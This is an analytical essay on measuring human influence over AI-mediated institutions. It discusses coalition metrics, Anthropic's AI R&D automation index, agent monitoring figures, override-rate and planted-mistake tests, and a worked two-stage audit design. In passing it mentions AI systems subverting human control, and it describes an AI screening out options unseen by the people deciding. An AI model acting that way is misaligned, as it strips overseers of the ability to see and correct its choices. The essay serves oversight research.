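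## An audit of human influence over AI-mediated institutions

The city studies and the surveys of mayors examined which people have influence. A newer question is how much influence people keep over an AI-mediated institution, an organization where AI systems prepare, make or carry out a substantial share of decisions. An example would be a benefits agency where a model recommends which applications to refuse and a caseworker signs the letters.

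*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions may stop answering to people as AI replaces human work and judgment. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions depend on their labour. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. If AI systems do most of that work, elections may continue while the government has less reason to care about the voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Competition could be enough to cause this even if no AI system seeks power, because organizations that keep people in charge may lose ground to those that don't.

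This kind of influence resembles that of a large employer whose interests a city council protects without being asked. A record of who took part in decisions would not show either kind of influence.

The argument is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that, like similar scenarios, it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. Measurements would be useful even to someone who doubts that assumption, because they could show whether people were losing influence over particular institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call for such metrics and suggest several, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against. Researchers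 who compared lists of city leaders had the same problem.

### Coalitions, dashboards and an index of AI-led work

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes metrics from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In the model, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The metrics describe how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

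Suppose three officials on a benefits panel decide by majority. Any two of them form a minimal coalition. If an AI system replaces one official and has an equal vote, the minimal coalitions are still pairs, but two of the three include the AI system. The agency might instead say that the AI recommendation stands unless both officials reject it. This is the same rule, because the recommendation still needs the support of only one official, but it sounds more like human control.

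Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An office where one human director decides everything also fits that description, so a researcher has to identify the coalition's members as well as count the coalitions.

They describe three ways people can lose influence. An institution can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a share in deciding, or let AI systems choose which options people see. The third, which they call agenda control, can leave the panel's voting rule unchanged. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

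*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. These metrics don't necessarily show how much influence people have, because AI's influence and people's influence can rise together. For example, a city that uses AI to translate its public meetings gives AI a role in every discussion but also lets more residents take part.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published more specific measures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, it does large portions under close human direction. At level 4, it completes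 most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5, no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

The index shows who does the work but not who controls it. Two researchers could both add to the 26 percent while having different amounts of influence over their research. One may gain influence by handing an experiment to Claude, because she can test ten ideas instead of one and discard the results she doesn't trust. The other may approve results that he no longer has time to understand.

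*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, makes this objection to adoption metrics in general. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense. The post recommends combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. It also argues against relying on formal control, because someone given a remote control for the universe hasn't gained much power if they don't know what the buttons do.

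*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of metrics, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human control. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking it, tracking their time would help show whether they are supervising the work or merely approving it. But a researcher can spend an hour checking a result and still be unable to change what the company does with it.

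### Four kinds of indicator

Most of these proposals have a counterpart in the study of community power. The table uses the benefits agency as an example.

| Kind of indicator | Example | Counterpart in city studies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority to approve or stop | Who must sign a refusal, and who may switch off the system | Positional method | Whether anyone uses the authority |
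| Judgments by staff and affected people | Caseworkers and applicants rate how much their objections count | Reputational method | Influence that respondents don't notice |
| Traced decisions | Files show what people wanted and what the agency did | Decisional method | Matters that nobody could raise |
| Usage proxies | The share of letters that AI drafts | Census and policy statistics | Whether the use strengthens or weakens people's control |

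When derived from an agency's rules, the coalition metrics mainly describe formal authority. The authority to stop an AI system is of little use if the agency can't manage without it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An agency could test this by switching off the system for a week. If it normally closes 1,000 cases a week and its staff can close 900 without AI, the director can realistically choose to stop using the system. If they can close only 100, the director may have the legal power to stop the system but be unable to keep it off for long.

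Anthropic's index is a proxy based on usage. Override rates are closer to tracing decisions, because they record what happened when a person and an AI system disagreed.

Staff judgments are easy to collect, but a review of an Anthropic staff survey suggests treating them cautiously. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the survey, which asked staff about the company's models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions (METR, 2026). METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

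A later investigation shows how far two indicators can differ within one organization. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

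The two figures measure different things, since each employee can work much faster without the company progressing at the same rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence for this reason and because employees had put little effort into their answers. An auditor who had only the polls could have greatly overestimated the acceleration, and staff may be no better at judging their influence over an AI system than at judging their productivity.

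An audit should also ask the people affected. People who apply for benefits can't see how an agency reaches its decisions, but they know whether anyone answered their complaints.

### Do reviewers change AI recommendations?

Few cases involving Anthropic's own AI agents reach a person, according to the company's figures. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached human reviewers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Human reviewers therefore received about one in every one to two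 million of the transcripts that system checked.

These figures do not show how often human reviewers changed anything. The monitor issued the blocks, and the count of cases sent to reviewers doesn't include what they did with them. Automated systems also selected those cases, so which ones reviewers saw depended on the monitoring as well as on the agents.

Even a measured override rate would be hard to interpret, because effective and ineffective reviewers can have the same rate. In a hypothetical example, two agencies each handle 1,000 AI recommendations, and caseworkers in each change 20 of them, an override rate of 2 percent. In the first agency, the AI system made 20 mistakes and the caseworkers corrected them all. In the second, it made 200 mistakes and they corrected 20.

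*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples they ought to flag and checking whether they do, which would distinguish the two agencies. Auditors could add mistaken recommendations about fictional applicants to the normal workload. In this example, caseworkers in the first agency should catch nearly all the planted mistakes, and those in the second about one in ten.

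A reply to the post warns that this test will mainly find the kinds of failure that auditors expect. The test can also overlook institutional reasons for failure, such as staff who fear liability or an agency that responds slowly to a problem staff have correctly identified. Auditors should therefore track whether each planted mistake is noticed, reported, and corrected. Suppose caseworkers notice 40 of 50 mistakes and report 25, and the agency corrects 10 before the letters go out. The caseworkers noticed 80 percent of the mistakes, but the agency corrected only 20 percent, so training caseworkers to notice more would not fix the larger problem.

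In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. As a further test, reviewers could likewise record a provisional decision before they see the AI recommendation. Suppose their provisional decisions differ from the recommendations in 30 of 100 cases, and they keep their own view in 6 and switch in 24. The agency's ordinary records would show agreement in 94 cases, but not that the reviewer had initially disagreed in 24 of them.

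A reviewer who gives way to the AI system hasn't always lost influence, because the system may have found a document that the reviewer overlooked. A second group of experts could judge the 24 cases without knowing which decisions came from AI. If these experts usually preferred the AI system's recommendations, the reviewers were probably right to change their minds.

### An illustrative audit of 200 agencies

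Planting mistakes and tracing decisions in every public agency would be expensive. A two-stage audit combines these methods with a questionnaire, which would be cheap. The agencies, scores and costs in the illustrative design below are all invented.

Auditors send a questionnaire to all 200 public agencies in a country that use AI to recommend decisions. At each agency, a manager, several caseworkers and several applicants answer questions about how much influence people have over the agency. The auditors turn the answers into a survey score from 0 to 100. They then trace decisions at 20 randomly chosen agencies.

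The tracing follows Dahl's definition of power. Auditors take 100 recommendations to which a caseworker or applicant objected and 100 similar ones to which nobody did. If the agency changed 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, the influence score is the difference, 40 points. The comparison is imperfect because people object more often to bad recommendations, some of which the agency might have corrected anyway. Auditors also need to examine agencies with hardly any objections separately, since people there may be satisfied or may have stopped trying to object.

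The auditors want to know the average influence score. They could use the average for the 20 traced agencies, but those 20 might happen to be unusually responsive. The survey can help to correct for this:

estimate = average traced score + b × (average survey score of all 200 − average survey score of the 20)

Here b is the average rise in the traced score for each extra point on the survey. Suppose the 20 agencies average 40 on tracing and 66 on the survey, while all 200 average 60 on the survey. If b is 0.5, the estimate is 40 + 0.5 × (60 − 66), or 37. The survey scores are much higher than the traced scores, but the correction uses only differences between survey scores, so if every agency overstates people's influence by the same amount, the overstatement cancels out.

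The improvement in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the survey and traced scores across agencies:

variance of the estimate ≈ σ²[(1 − ρ²)/20 + ρ²/200]

σ² is the variance of traced scores between agencies, and ρ² is the proportion of that variance the survey can predict. The audit averages the predictable part over 200 agencies but has only 20 for the rest. Without the survey, the variance would be σ²/20. The next table assumes that σ is 20 points.

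| Correlation (ρ) | Reduction in variance | Standard error, in points | Agencies to trace for the same precision without a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 4.4 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.9 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 44% | 3.3 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 2.3 | 74 |

The formula treats the 200 agencies as a random sample from a larger group. If the auditors care only about these 200, the survey's average has no sampling error, because the survey covers all of them. The reductions are then slightly larger, at 25 percent for a correlation of 0.5 and 81 percent for 0.9.

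The correlation ρ also determines whether the survey is worth its cost. Suppose tracing one agency costs as much as surveying 50. For the price of surveying all 200, the auditors could trace four more agencies, which would reduce the variance by 17 percent. The survey is a better use of the money if ρ is 0.5, but a poor one if ρ is 0.2. The 50-to-1 ratio is a guess, since community researchers seldom recorded what their methods cost.

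### Measuring agreement before trusting the survey

The auditors have to estimate ρ from the 20 agencies where they have both scores, because they can't look it up in advance. In the community studies, agreement between methods ranged from no better than chance to considerable, depending on what the researchers compared.

With only twenty agencies, the estimated correlation is rough. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the survey might be almost useless or quite informative. Narrowing that range to about 0.1 on either side would require tracing more than 200 agencies, which is more than the country has. The auditors should publish the range with the estimate.

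They also have to estimate b from the same 20 agencies, and errors in that estimate add error that the formula ignores. If scores follow a bell curve, the corrected average is less precise than the simple average of the 20 when the true correlation is below about 0.24. At a correlation of 0.5, variance falls by about 19 percent, not the 23 percent the formula gives.

Without any tracing, the auditors would not know how much the survey overstates people's influence. In the example, they would report an average of 60 when the best estimate is 37. Surveying more agencies would make the average more precise but would not correct the overstatement.

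A good estimate of the average doesn't justify publishing a ranking of agencies either. Like the census proxies, a survey with a correlation of 0.5 would put about a third of the 200 agencies in the wrong half of the ranking, and even a correlation of 0.9 would misplace about 29. An agency the survey places near the bottom is a good candidate for tracing, but the survey score alone is weak grounds for accusing it of ignoring people.

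The auditors must choose the 20 agencies themselves. If agencies volunteer, the volunteers will probably be those with the best procedures, and the relationship between the two scores may be different in the others. The people who answer the survey should not select the case files. If a manager exaggerated in the questionnaire and then supplied 200 flattering files, the two scores would agree because the manager had inflated both.

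### Influence over an agency is not a list of leaders

Comparing the audit with community studies helps with its design, but the two produce different kinds of results. Researchers who used two methods in the same city could count the names that appeared on both lists. The audit gives each agency a score, and two scores for the same agency can match without showing whose wishes it follows.

AI can move influence from some people to others. Kulveit and colleagues note that human officials can question or refuse orders, whereas AI systems, if a government successfully controls them, don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. A director who replaces 500 caseworkers with a model that follows her instructions has increased her own influence and ended theirs. An audit that treated all human influence as equal might find no loss. Auditors should therefore calculate separate scores for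 applicants, caseworkers, managers and elected officials.

Counting the AI system as one more actor can also mislead, just as counting a company's lawyer in place of its head can. If a model refuses more housing claims after an update, the cause might be a manager's new target, a supplier's design choice or an unintended fault. Auditors need to find out who chose the settings and who could have changed them.

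### Gaming and missing evidence

Hunter's informants had little reason to prepare for his visit, but an agency that expects an audit can change its answers, procedures or records.

Suppose half the agencies have traced scores of 20 and survey scores of 40, while the other half have traced scores of 60 and survey scores of 80. The government then publishes the survey results. The lower-scoring half respond by adding a button that caseworkers must press to approve each recommendation, and their survey scores rise to 80. Nothing else changes. The average survey score rises from 60 to 80, while the average traced score stays at 40. In the first round, each extra survey point corresponded to one extra traced point. An auditor who kept using that relationship would report that people's influence had risen by 20 points.

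To detect this, the auditors would have to trace a new random group in each round and keep the choice secret until the work began. They would also have to ask the same questions in every round and compare more than two dates, as the restudies of cities showed. A new group of 20 can still miss a few agencies that falsify records, but it should reveal a change as widespread as the one in the example.

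Companies can control the evidence more directly. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that empirical information about automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Giving outside auditors access helps, but others may still be unable to check the auditors' work. Anthropic let METR see confidential data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

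In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, and a public agency might have similar ones, such as keeping its fraud checks secret. As a possible compromise, a second team could receive the same confidential files and score a random sample of them without knowing the first team's results. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but it could see how closely the two teams agreed.

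### Can AI rate human influence?

Tracing decisions takes time, so auditors may want an AI system to read the files and assign scores. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for its index, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

The rater may have the same blind spot as the system under review. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim because it overlooks an unusual exemption. A similar model, used as the rater, overlooks the same exemption and records the caseworker's approval of the recommendation as sound. A human rater might also miss it, but would be less likely to consistently miss the same exemptions as the first model.

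Shared errors are especially harmful in a two-stage audit because they look like agreement. Suppose one AI system produces the survey scores from written answers and the traced scores from case files. If the same bias causes half the variation in each set of scores and the rest is unrelated, the scores will correlate at 0.5. The formula then predicts a 23 percent reduction in variance, although the survey contains no information about people's real influence.

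AI raters could still be useful for sorting files or finding every objection in a long record. Researchers should score a random sample of the same cases before seeing the AI ratings, and include some that the AI considered unimportant. If they check only the cases the AI flags, they can't find out what it misses. AI and human ratings could also agree because both depend on the same misleading file, so interviews with applicants are a better check than a second reading of the file.

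### Options that nobody sees

An AI system that controls an agenda can keep demands from coming up for decision, a problem Bachrach and Baratz described. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls this control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options the system has left out.

Suppose a housing department receives 500 repair requests a month. An AI system selects 20, and a committee approves 12 of them and rejects 8. The committee has full formal authority, its members say they are in charge, and its records show that it rejects 40 percent of what the AI system proposes. Every kind of indicator in the table could suggest strong human control, even though the AI system eliminated 480 requests before the committee made any decisions. This includes the usage proxy, if it counts only the decisions that AI makes.

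Agenda control is easier to test here than it was in New Haven, because the department has a record of the requests that the AI system left out. Auditors could pick 20 of those 480 requests at random and mix them with the 20 on the shortlist, without telling the committee which is which. If the committee approves 12 of the shortlisted requests and only 1 of the others, the AI system is mostly leaving out requests that the committee would have rejected. If the committee approves 11 of the others, the AI system has been making choices that the committee would want to make for itself.

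The result would still depend on what the committee knows. If the AI system also summarizes the tenants' requests, it can make a serious leak sound minor, so the auditors should give the committee the originals.

This test can't recover requests that the department never received. The online form might have no category for damp, or tenants might have given up after earlier refusals. Wolfinger's criticism applies here, because silence alone doesn't show that anyone suppressed a demand. Auditors could visit a random sample of homes and compare the repairs each home needs with the requests its tenants made. If many homes had damp but few tenants had reported it, the auditors could ask the other tenants why they hadn't.
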